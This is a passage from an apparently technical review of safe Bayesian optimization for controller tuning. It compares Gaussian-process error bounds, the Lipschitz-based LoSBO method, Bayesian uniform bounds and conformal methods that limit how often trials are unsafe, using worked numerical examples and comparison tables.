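The gambler profits when the forecast was closer to the result than the true function was. For R-sub-Gaussian noise this factor is at most 1 on average, whatever rule chose x_s, so Ville's inequality applies as before. If the gambler spreads the stake over forecasts drawn from a GP with covariance (R²/λ)k, then with probability at least 1 − δ, in every round,

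Σ_s (y_s − f(x_s))² ≤ ρ_t²

ρ_t² = λ y_tᵀ(K_t + λI)⁻¹y_t + R²[log det(I + K_t/λ) + 2 log(1/δ)].

The GP's prediction minimizes Σ_s (y_s − g(x_s))² + λ‖g‖² over all functions g, and the first term of ρ_t² is this minimum value. The inequality therefore limits how much worse the true function can fit the data than the prediction does.

The engineer now has two facts about f: it fits the data to within ρ_t, and its norm is at most B. Adding λ times the second to the first gives an interval of the usual form, μ_t(x) ± β_tσ_t(x), with

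β_t = √( B² + (R²/λ)[log det(I + K_t/λ) + 2 log(1/δ)] ).

This bound uses the same quantities as the thesis's formula, but it takes the square root of the sum of the squares of B and the noise term instead of adding the two directly. The result is always smaller, by a factor of at most √2. In the example, β falls from 6.01 to 4.49, and the certified range grows from ±0.24 to ±0.32.

Adding the two facts together throws information away, however. Flynn and Reeb's exact bound is the highest value at x among functions that satisfy both. In the example, the first fact says that f(0) is within 0.136 of 1.5. A function that reaches at least 1.36 at x = 0 has already used up much of its permitted norm, so it can't also fall steeply nearby. The lowest possible value at x is

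1.36 k(x, 0) − 1.46 √(1 − k(x, 0)²),

where 1.46 is √(2² − 1.36²). This stays above zero out to x = 0.79, more than three times as far as under the thesis's bound. The noise assumption is unchanged, and the bound still covers every gain, every round and adaptive sampling. Far from the data, the interval also never goes beyond the ±2 that the norm bound implies.

### Turning two constraints into one search

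To find the highest value among all functions that satisfy two constraints, Flynn and Reeb first reduce the search to a convex problem with one more variable than there are measurements. Solving this problem took more than 15 seconds per step after 200 measurements. Their practical version uses the dual problem, which replaces the search over functions with a search over a single number α.

Any function that satisfies both constraints also satisfies their weighted sum,

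‖f‖² + (1/α) Σ_s (y_s − f(x_s))² ≤ B² + ρ_t²/α,

for every positive α. The functions allowed by this single constraint form an ellipsoid, centred on the GP prediction that uses α as its nominal noise variance. The highest value at x within the ellipsoid has a closed form:

μ_α(x) + σ_α(x) √( B² + ρ_t²/α − y_tᵀ(K_t + αI)⁻¹y_t ).

The subscript α means the GP formulas use α in place of λ. The last term under the root is the part of the allowance that any function needs to account for the data, so the width depends on the measured results.

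Every α gives a valid upper bound, and except in degenerate cases the smallest of these bounds equals the highest value that the two constraints allow. The best α depends on the gain. A small α usually works well near the data, but a very large one is better far away, because the measurements then have little effect on the GP and the formula approaches B. Choosing α after seeing the results doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because the guaranteed probability is that the two constraints hold, and α only affects how tight a bound the formula derives from them.

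Flynn and Reeb tried five values of α at each input, which took a little under five times as long as a single formula but still less than 0.02 seconds per step. They tested the resulting bound in GP-UCB with three adjustable inputs, B = 10 and 1,000 rounds. Across six kernels, the total loss was 61% to 76% lower than with the thesis's bound. For a squared exponential kernel with length scale 0.5, it was 32 instead of 137. These search problems had no safety constraint, so only calculations like the one above suggest a benefit for SafeOpt so far.

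### Noise with a hard limit

Many sensors have errors that can't exceed a known size. In *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025) assume a limit on the noise energy, Σ_s ε_s² ≤ Γ², and nothing about probability. They look for the highest value at x that any function can take if its norm is at most B and it could have produced the data with noise inside the limit.

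Mathematically, this is Flynn and Reeb's problem with Γ in place of ρ_t, and the solution is the same formula, minimised over α. But Γ is an assumption, whereas ρ_t follows from the noise being sub-Gaussian with mean zero. If Γ is right, the interval never fails, so there is no δ. The noise may also be biased or correlated, and the inputs may depend on it in any way. Γ also allows for the battery that runs down during a session, as long as the drift stays within it.

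Such a bound may stop shrinking because it can't assume that errors cancel. Suppose that each noise term is at most 0.1 in size, so that Γ² = 0.01t after t runs. If all the runs are at x = 0, the energy limit allows every f(0) within

√(0.01 − s²)

of the average result, where s² is the variance of the results around their average. The number of runs has dropped out. For noise spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the half-width stays near 0.08 however often the engineer repeats the run, because the results could all share a bias of that size. Flynn and Reeb's half-width at x = 0 is 0.136 after ten runs, but it falls below 0.08 after about 30 and continues towards zero.

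Lahr and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. They drew random functions with norm 1 and noise bounded by 0.01, and compared the total area of the intervals for up to 1,000 measurements. With few data, their bound was much tighter than the thesis's at δ = 0.01. Their bound then stopped improving, and the thesis's eventually became narrower. They warn that the shrinking intervals are misleading if the noise is biased or correlated.

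### A separate limit for each measurement

A limit on each noise term gives more information than a limit on the total noise energy. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) uses a dual problem with one parameter for each noise constraint, which amounts to giving every measurement its own nominal noise variance. Any point where the gradient of the dual objective is zero is a global minimum, so ordinary gradient descent can search for it. The engineer can also stop early, because every setting of the parameters gives a valid bound. The method covers functions with several outputs and noise limits that depend on direction.

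When each noise term has its own limit, repeated runs can narrow the bound a great deal. If every noise term is at most 0.1 in size, then f(0) lies between the highest result minus 0.1 and the lowest result plus 0.1. For evenly spread noise, ten runs typically narrow this range to about ±0.02. This works only because such noise often comes close to its limit. If the engineer cautiously assumed a limit of 0.2 for the same noise, the half-width could never fall below 0.1.

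Some older closed-form bounds for bounded noise are the same dual with the parameters fixed in advance, so they are wider than necessary. Others are wider because they bound two parts of the error separately and add the results. Lahr and colleagues compared several methods on a simulated quadrotor whose unknown accelerations depend on its tilt. Wind disturbs the measurements by up to 4 units horizontally and 0.5 vertically. The table gives the average excess width, on a scale where 0 is the optimal bound and 1 is the bound that holds before any data are collected.

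| Method | Excess, 100 measurements | Time | Excess, 1,000 measurements | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex solver, true wind limits | 0.00 | 0.7 s | 0.00 | 303 s |
| Dual, 100 gradient steps | 0.00 | 1.5 s | 0.15 | 5.1 s |
| Convex solver, one limit of 4 in all directions | 0.22 | 0.2 s | 0.19 | 34 s |
| Closed form, one limit of 4 | 0.70 | 0.01 s | 0.71 | 0.05 s |

Describing the wind accurately removes about 0.2 of the excess, and solving the problem exactly instead of using the closed form removes about 0.5. With 1,000 measurements, 100 gradient steps did not reach the optimum, because most of the best parameter values were infinite.

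### A closed form, and a certificate that needs more than it has

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) derive the closed form in that table in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*. They split the error into a part due to unexplored regions and a part due to noise, and use the measured results to shrink the first part. That first part is at most σ_t(x)√(B² − c), where c is the smallest value of zᵀ(K_t + λI)⁻¹z over all lists z of function values that the noise limit allows.

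The error from noise can be bounded in two ways if the noise is at most m in magnitude. The deterministic bound is m Σ_i |h_i(x)|, where h_i(x) are the weights in the prediction. The probabilistic bound also assumes that the noise is independent with mean zero. It is m√(2 log(2/δ))‖h(x)‖, which shrinks as errors average out. This bound holds at one input chosen in advance, for data whose inputs didn't depend on the noise.

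On five-variable car dynamics with a squared exponential kernel, the average width was 5.6 for the probabilistic version and 14.0 for the thesis's bound. On a two-variable linear system, the average widths were 0.57 and 5.72. Part of this difference arises because Reed and colleagues ran the thesis's bound with λ slightly above 1, which Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem requires but the thesis doesn't. In the ten-run example, that choice alone widens the thesis's interval at x = 0 from ±0.19 to ±0.76. The linear system is also an awkward benchmark because the squared exponential space contains no linear functions, so no value of B is valid.

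Their safety application uses a barrier function, a function of the state that is small where the system starts and at least 1 outside the safe set. If the function's expected value can rise by at most b per step, the chance of leaving the safe set within N steps is at most Nb plus the function's starting value. To calculate b, they take the worst case over the GP bound in each region of the safe set. For a simulated pendulum over one step, they certified safety with probability 0.999 using their probabilistic bound, 0.923 using their deterministic bound and 0.499 using an older deterministic bound. Over ten steps, the certified probability stays above 0.999 with the probabilistic bound but drops to about 0.23 with their deterministic bound and to zero with the older one.

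The proof behind the best figure has a gap. The barrier requires the interval to hold at every state at once, but the probabilistic theorem covers one state at a time. Reed and colleagues try to fix this by using the largest width in each region, but the noise can still cause a failure at a different state in each repetition. Teutsch and colleagues likewise classify the bound as not uniform. The stated 95% confidence therefore doesn't follow. The 0.923 figure doesn't have this problem if the noise limit, the kernel and B are right.

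The certificates also use a kernel that first passes the inputs through a trained neural network. On the linear system, pretraining the network on 1,000 samples cut the average probabilistic width from 0.57 to 0.15. Reed and colleagues argue that the same B should remain adequate for the new kernel, but they don't prove it, so the narrower width depends on an extra assumption about the norm.

### Separate allowances that hold everywhere

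Teutsch and colleagues supply the missing uniformity in 2026. Their bound adds the exact allowance Bσ̃_t(x) to a noise allowance from the grid method described earlier. For sub-Gaussian noise, a grid of Z points and a single check, the noise allowance is

R‖h(x)‖ √(2 log(4Z/δ)) plus a margin for the space between grid points.

A finer grid reduces the margin but increases Z. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of adjustable gains, but only its logarithm enters the formula. In the ten-run example, the half-width at x = 0 is about 0.21, slightly more than the thesis's 0.19. The separation helps away from x = 0, and the certified range is ±0.59.

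In simulations with B = 5 and up to three input variables, this bound covered a smaller total area than the thesis's in every setting, and the difference was larger in higher dimensions. The 2021 fixed-input bound of Fiedler and colleagues was up to 7.5% tighter when data were scarce, but it became looser by comparison as its noise factor grew.

The control benchmark has one state x and a command u with |u| ≤ 2.05. The next state is 0.5x + u − 1 + f(x), where f(x) = exp(−x²) sin(10x) is unknown to the controller, and this next state must be at least 0.05x. Teutsch and colleagues define the success rate as the share of 1,000 test states at which some command satisfies the constraint for every value of f inside the interval. The thesis's bound had the lowest success rate. The 2021 fixed-input bound had the highest rate with few data, by less than 1.1%, and the new bound had the highest with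 many. After 1,000 measurements, the new bound also gave the lowest control costs, close to those of a controller that knows f.

These success rates compare the widths of the bounds, but they don't describe a controller with a valid guarantee, because all three bounds used B = 1 and the norm of f is about 2.4. Just matching the function's values of 0.98 at x = 0.15 and −0.98 at x = −0.15 takes a norm of at least 1.38 under the benchmark's kernel, which has a length scale of 0.05. A valid B would widen all the intervals and could only lower the success rates.

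The grid method also handles noise with heavier tails than the standard theorems allow. With chi-squared noise, a version designed for that class of noise found a safe command at 71.6% of the test states after 1,000 measurements. A version that assumes only a limit on the variance never found one. It uses Chebyshev's inequality, so its noise allowance grows with √Z instead of √(log Z).

### What the improvements depend on

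The table applies each bound to the ten-run example. For the bounds that need a hard limit on the noise, the noise is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, which also satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition with R = 0.1.

| Bound | Noise assumption | All inputs at once | Adaptive sampling | Computation | Certified gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis, and Fiedler and colleagues once corrected | sub-Gaussian, mean zero | yes | yes | one formula | ±0.24 |
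| Flynn and Reeb, exact | sub-Gaussian, mean zero | yes | yes | search over one number per input | ±0.79 |
| Teutsch and colleagues | sub-Gaussian, mean zero; other classes possible | yes | no | one formula and a grid size | ±0.59 |
| Reed and colleagues, probabilistic | hard limit, independent, mean zero | no | no | one quadratic program per data set | ±0.85 |
| Reed and colleagues, deterministic | hard limit | yes | yes | one quadratic program per data set | ±0.85 |
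| Lahr and colleagues, 2025 | limit on total energy | yes | yes | search over one number per input | ±0.83 |
| Lahr and colleagues, 2026 | hard limit on each term | yes | yes | search over one number per measurement, per input | ±0.89 |

Most of the improvement comes from better mathematics. Flynn and Reeb's bound changes the interval from ±0.24 to ±0.79 without any new assumption, by enforcing the norm bound separately and using the measured results. Assuming a hard noise limit improves the interval by at most another 0.10 here. It also removes the failure probability and the need for unbiased noise, but a single reading outside the limit can invalidate the interval.

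The ranking of these bounds can change in a long session. Flynn and Reeb's ρ_t still contains the log determinant, and the lower bound discussed earlier shows that, for some kernels and sampling rules, the usual kind of interval can't avoid the growth of that term. Teutsch and colleagues' noise factor grows only with the square root of a logarithm, but their result requires the inputs to be fixed in advance, which SafeOpt doesn't do.

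An engineer whose noise has a hard limit and mean zero can intersect the deterministic interval with Flynn and Reeb's. The deterministic interval always holds, so the intersection still fails with probability at most δ. The deterministic interval would usually be narrower early on, and Flynn and Reeb's would usually be narrower later.

The choice of B matters just as much with the newer bounds. Flynn and Reeb found that a loose value can harm performance, as it does in the example, where raising B from 2 to 4 shrinks their certified range from ±0.79 to ±0.35.

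## Can safety be guaranteed without a bound on the norm?

An engineer who can't justify a value of B has to base the guarantee on something else. The methods below don't use B. LoSBO needs a limit on how steeply performance can change, the Bayesian bounds need a prior that describes the machine correctly, and the conformal methods allow some unsafe trials. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) relaxes the noise assumption, allowing any noise the engineer can sample from, but it still assumes a known RKHS norm.

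### A slope limit and a noise limit

The original SafeOpt already uses a slope limit, the Lipschitz constant L. In their 2024 paper, Fiedler and colleagues build the whole safety guarantee on L and a hard limit E on the size of the noise. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO), certifies a gain x after a trial at x_t with result y_t if

y_t − E − L·d(x_t, x) ≥ h.

The measured result y_t exceeds the true performance by at most E, so f(x_t) ≥ y_t − E. Between x_t and x, performance can fall by at most L·d(x_t, x), so f(x) ≥ h. This proof doesn't use the GP and involves no failure probability δ, so every trial is safe if L and E are right.

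LoSBO still uses the GP to choose which certified gain to try next, so a bad kernel or a poorly chosen β can slow the search but can't make it unsafe. The engineer can therefore refit the length scale after every run and treat β = 2 as a tuning choice.

In the running example, a norm of at most 2 implies a slope of at most 2 per length scale, so assuming L = 2 is weaker than assuming B = 2. With E = 0.1 and h = 0, a single result of 1.5 certifies gains from −0.70 to 0.70. The thesis's bound certified only −0.24 to 0.24 after ten runs.

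Only noise that makes a result too high can do harm, and the noise limit E may vary with the gain and over time. If the noise has no hard limit but is R-sub-Gaussian, each noise term exceeds R√(2 log(T/δ)) with probability at most δ/T. Using this value as E therefore keeps a session of T trials safe with probability at least 1 − δ. For 20 trials and δ = 0.01, E is 3.9R.

A safe gain can still return a result below h if the noise is negative, and an operator who sees this may trigger an emergency stop. To avoid these false alarms, Fiedler and colleagues suggest setting E to twice the noise limit. The true performance of every newly certified gain is then above h by at least the noise limit, so noise can't push its results below h.

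### LoSBO against SafeOpt with the proved β

Fiedler and colleagues ran LoSBO with β = 2 on the same 100 functions of norm 10 that they used to test SafeOpt. Only 0.018% of LoSBO's runs failed to get started, compared with 30.40% of SafeOpt's runs with the proved β, and LoSBO's average final performance was 90.90%, compared with 82.45%. It tried no unsafe inputs either.

The first trial explains much of the difference. With the paper's settings, the proved β is about 10.4 after one trial, and σ at the tested input is 0.0995. SafeOpt's lower bound there is therefore about 1.03 below the prediction, while LoSBO subtracts only 0.02 from the measured value. Both algorithms then apply the same slope limit.

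Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the test functions themselves, and the theorem rules out violations when L is valid. The absence of violations is therefore weak evidence about real machines. The test does show that an engineer who has a good slope limit loses a lot of exploration by also requiring the norm-based bound.

LoSBO also stays safe when the kernel is wrong. By contrast, when the GP's length scale was four times too long, SafeOpt with the proved β tried unsafe inputs in 12.57% of all runs, according to the paper. The paper also reports 943 unsafe runs out of 10,000 (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, because the worst function's rate can't be lower than the average, but both are far above the allowed 1%.

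### Where would a slope limit come from?

L is also unknown, and the 2026 review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* says that finding an upper bound on it is "not trivial". Fiedler and colleagues argue that a slope limit at least has a clear meaning, namely how sensitive performance is to the gain, and that control engineers have long combined slope and noise limits when identifying systems. Their 2025 paper suggests getting the bound from physical knowledge or high-fidelity simulation, and leaves practitioners to judge each case. According to the review, Menn and colleagues (2024) have used the method to tune a car's lateral controller.

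If two results measured a distance d apart differ by more than L·d + 2E, the proposed L is too small. As with B, no data can confirm that L is large enough. The advantage of LoSBO's Lipschitz bound over a norm bound is that engineers already reason about L.

A valid L may also be much larger than the slope over most of the range, because it has to cover the steepest part. In the earlier example, where performance is 1 up to x = 1 and then falls to −4 by x = 1.1, L must be at least 50. With L = 50, an exact result of 1 certifies only 0.02 length scales on either side, so crossing the flat stretch takes about 50 trials. The direct rule certifies even less, about 0.004 length scales on either side, when B is set to 11.6, the function's norm under the roughest Matérn kernel.

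If performance varies continuously, the engineer can ignore how steeply it falls once it is below the threshold h, even if an unstable controller makes it collapse. Performance has to cross h on the way from a tested gain to an unsafe one, so the slope limit only has to hold until performance reaches h.

### Safe but possibly stuck

LoSBO gives up SafeOpt's guarantee of coming close to the best value that can be reached safely. In SafeOpt, repeated trials raise the lower bound towards the true performance, so the safe set grows. LoSBO uses each result separately, so repetition helps only if the noise is favourable.

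Suppose the noise is at most 0.1, the engineer sets E = 0.2 to avoid false alarms, L is 2, and the next candidate is 0.1 away from the tested gain. If performance at the tested gain is 0.25 above h, the candidate is safe, because performance can fall by at most 0.2 between the two. But the highest possible measurement at the tested gain is 0.35 above h, and 0.35 − 0.2 − 0.2 is negative, so LoSBO never certifies the candidate from measurements there. An overconfident GP can also keep LoSBO from ever trying a certified gain, by predicting that the gain is too poor to help enlarge the safe set.

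Fiedler and colleagues suspect that such cases exist but saw none in their experiments. They also argue that an engineer can adjust β if the search performs poorly, since β no longer affects safety. Adjusting β can help when the GP is overconfident, but not when the certification rule itself keeps the search from progressing.

### More than a few gains

SafeOpt and LoSBO both search a grid, which becomes impractical beyond about three adjustable gains. The slope rule makes the grid unnecessary. Each useful trial certifies a ball of radius (y_t − E − h)/L around the tested input, and the safe set is the union of these balls. Fiedler and colleagues' variant, LoS-GP-UCB, searches each ball for the highest value of μ_t(x) + βσ_t(x) with an ordinary gradient method, starting from several points, and tries the best input it finds. LoSBO's safety proof also applies to this variant.

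On functions of one variable, LoS-GP-UCB did slightly worse than LoSBO but still better than SafeOpt with the proved β. Fiedler and colleagues also ran it on benchmark functions with two, six and ten variables, with 100 repetitions of 100 trials each. They compared it only with random search, a weak competitor, and again obtained L by evaluating the functions on a fine grid. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm can run in ten dimensions, but not that anyone could find a useful L for a real machine with ten gains.

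### Taking the prior literally

Lederer and colleagues remove B in a different way. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, assume that f is a draw from the GP prior and that the noise is independent and normal with known variance. Their proof works as follows:

1. Given the data, f(x) at any one input is normal with mean μ_t(x) and standard deviation σ_t(x). It lies more than βσ_t(x) from the mean with probability at most exp(−β²/2).
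2. A grid with spacing τ covers the range with M points. Choosing β = √(2 log(M/δ)) limits the chance of a failure anywhere on the grid to δ.
3. Between grid points, f and μ_t change by at most L_f·τ and L_μ·τ, where L_f and L_μ are their slope limits, and σ_t changes by at most some ω.

At every input, the error is then at most

βσ_t(x) + (L_f + L_μ)τ + βω.

The grid exists only in the proof, so τ can be tiny. Lederer and colleagues use 10⁻⁸. With that value, setting L_f to 200 instead of 2 widens the interval by only two millionths, whereas the same mistake in LoSBO shrinks the certified range a hundredfold. Lederer and colleagues also derive a slope limit from the prior. In their simulation, this limit was 10 to 100 times too large, which did no harm.

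The bound allows adaptive sampling, because the GP's distribution given the data doesn't depend on how the engineer chose the inputs. But it covers only one round at a time, so a guarantee for a whole session requires dividing δ among the rounds.

Dropping B can widen the interval in a short session. For the ten runs at one gain, with δ = 0.01, τ = 10⁻⁸ and a range ten length scales wide, β is 7.1 and the half-width at x = 0 is 0.25, compared with 0.19 for the thesis's bound. SafeOpt's direct rule would certify ±0.20 instead of ±0.24. Dropping B helps in long sessions, because β contains no log determinant and grows only as the grid used in the proof gets finer.

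### The robot arm

Lederer and colleagues apply the bound to a simulated arm with two joints. The arm's state consists of two angles and two velocities, and a GP learns the unknown accelerations from 81 points in the middle of that four-dimensional space. The controller cancels the predicted accelerations and uses feedback to pull the arm towards the desired path. Far from the path, the feedback outweighs any model error that the bound allows, so the arm moves closer. With 99% probability under the prior, the arm settles into a region around the path and stays there.

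This region is conservative. For a similar simulation, they attribute this partly to the 1% failure probability δ, but the grid has a far larger effect. In four dimensions with τ = 10⁻⁸, β is about 13.1, and raising δ tenfold would lower it only to 13.0.

The 2019 formula for the region also contains a mistake that makes the region too small. With the arm's feedback gain of 7, a constant model error of 0.7 leaves a tracking error of 0.1, but the formula allows only 0.071. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2021) replaces the formula with one that avoids this problem.

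### Is a draw from the prior a weaker assumption?

Lederer and colleagues argue that assuming the function is a draw from the Gaussian process is less restrictive than bounding its RKHS norm, because the draws fill a much larger space than the RKHS. For the squared exponential kernel, they describe this space as all continuous functions, which overstates the gain. Draws can come close to any continuous function, but with probability one they have derivatives of every order, so both assumptions rule out a function with a kink.

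The stated probability also depends on the prior's length scale and variance. The 2021 paper shows how badly fitting these can go wrong, using a function of two variables that is practically zero on one half of its domain and reaches ±8 on the other. All 20 measurements come from the flat half, so an ordinary fit has no information about the steep half. Lederer and colleagues restrict the fit to priors whose draws can plausibly reach a stated maximum and slope. Over 1,000 repetitions, this made the bound much more reliable. But the engineer must supply the maximum and the slope, so this method also requires knowledge of the function.

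The more basic objection is that the 99% is an average over functions drawn from the prior, so the bound may still fail in nearly every session on a particular machine. Fiedler and colleagues consider the approach unsuitable for SafeOpt for this reason.

The frequentist δ leaves out any doubt about B. The Bayesian figure is better only if the prior expresses what the engineer believes, and many engineers choose the squared exponential kernel because it is convenient.

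### Unknown length scales

The Bayesian setting does offer a way to handle a kernel fitted to the data, which the frequentist theorems don't cover. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, put a prior on the length scales and use the data to find a range that contains the true ones with, say, 95% probability. They then calculate σ with the shortest length scales in that range, which makes uncertainty grow fastest away from the data. The error bound is

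γ(β + 2‖y_t‖/√λ) σ_short(x),

where β is the largest Bayesian multiplier for any length scale in the range. The factor γ is the square root of the ratio of the longest to the shortest length scale, multiplied over all inputs. The term with ‖y_t‖ allows for the different predictions that different length scales give.

That term makes the proved bound impractical. For ten results averaging 1.5 with λ = 0.01, it equals 95, so the interval at x = 0 is at least ±3.0. Capone and colleagues suggest replacing the term with a smaller value if the predictions turn out to differ little. In their experiments, they replace the whole multiplier, using ±1.41σ for every method, because the theoretical value is so large. The table gives the share of test results outside the interval.

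| Data set | Training points | 2022 method | Ordinary fitted GP | Average over length scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 50 | 19% | 41% | 36% |
| Boston house prices | 450 | 35% | 48% | 44% |
| Wine quality | 200 | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Sarcos robot arm | 850 | 8% | 98% | 76% |
| Sarcos robot arm | 10,000 | 1% | 97% | not run |

With a correct model, ±1.41σ would miss about 16% of the time at any one input. The ordinary GP's 98% on the robot data shows how overconfident a fitted kernel can be, and the shorter length scales correct most of this. But the new method's failures on the house prices rose from 19% to 35% with more data, so it is a better heuristic, not a safety guarantee. In 100 simulations of a one-link arm with only ten training points, the new method kept the tracking error within the chosen limit, and the other two methods didn't. The theorem doesn't cover that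 result either, because the multiplier was again a fixed constant.

### Limiting how often trials are unsafe

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, make no assumption about f at all. They promise that at most a chosen fraction α of the T trials will be unsafe. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that adjust a model's intervals according to how often they have failed. Here the algorithm keeps SafeOpt's direct rule but changes β after every trial, using a running score:

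Δ_{t+1} = Δ_t + η(err_t − a).

The error err_t is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise, η is a step size, and a is slightly below α. When Δ lies between 0 and 1, the algorithm sets β so that a normal variable falls within β standard deviations of its mean with probability Δ. If Δ is zero or less, β is zero and the algorithm uses the GP's mean prediction with no margin for error. If Δ reaches 1, β is infinite and the algorithm can choose only from the safe seed set.

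The guarantee follows from this last rule. No violation can happen while Δ is 1 or more, so Δ never rises more than one step above 1. Δ equals its starting value plus η times the number of violations so far, minus η·a·t, so limiting Δ also limits the number of violations. With a bad GP, the machine returns to the seed set more often, but the limit still holds.

With T = 100, α = 0.1, η = 1 and a starting score of zero, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a = 0.081. If the first trial is unsafe, Δ rises to 0.92 and β to about 1.75. If the second trial is then safe and the third unsafe, Δ reaches 1.76, and the machine must spend the next ten trials in the seed set. At most ten of the 100 trials can be unsafe.

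This guarantee is much weaker than never failing. A long safe stretch lowers Δ, which makes the algorithm less cautious. After 50 safe trials, it can make five unsafe ones in a row before β rises above zero. A violation counts the same whether performance falls just below the threshold or the machine breaks. The algorithm also adjusts only after a violation, which is too late if the first one wrecks the machine.

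The guarantee can't be tightened to zero violations. Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for every positive α, but their proof works only if a is positive, which requires αT to be greater than 1, so the engineer must accept the possibility of at least one unsafe trial. If safety measurements are noisy, the bound on the violation rate holds only with probability 1 − δ, and the engineer must know a bound on the tail of the noise.

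Limiting the violation rate suits problems where failures are harmful but tolerable. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a company that tests candidate drugs and wants few of them to show side effects. *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies conformal methods to safe reinforcement learning.

### What each method asks of the engineer

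All the methods for choosing gains in the table also need a safe seed set.

| Method | What the engineer must know | What it promises | Can the engineer check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt with the proved β | kernel, B, noise constant R; L for the original rule | no unsafe trial, with probability 1 − δ over the noise | data can refute B but not confirm it |
| LoSBO and LoS-GP-UCB (Fiedler and colleagues) | slope limit L, noise limit E | no unsafe trial | partly, from physics or a good simulator; data can refute L but not confirm it |
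| Bayesian bound (Lederer and colleagues) | correct prior, normal noise with known variance | error bound holds with probability 1 − δ, averaged over functions and noise | not with one machine; partly with many similar ones |
| Unknown length scales (Capone and colleagues) | kernel family, prior on the length scales, normal noise | the same kind of average, but with a very wide proved bound | not with one machine; partly with many similar ones |
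| Conformal calibration (Zhang and colleagues) | whether each trial was unsafe, or a limit on the noise tail | at most a fraction α of trials unsafe; with noise, with probability 1 − δ | largely, by testing the seed set and the safety sensor |
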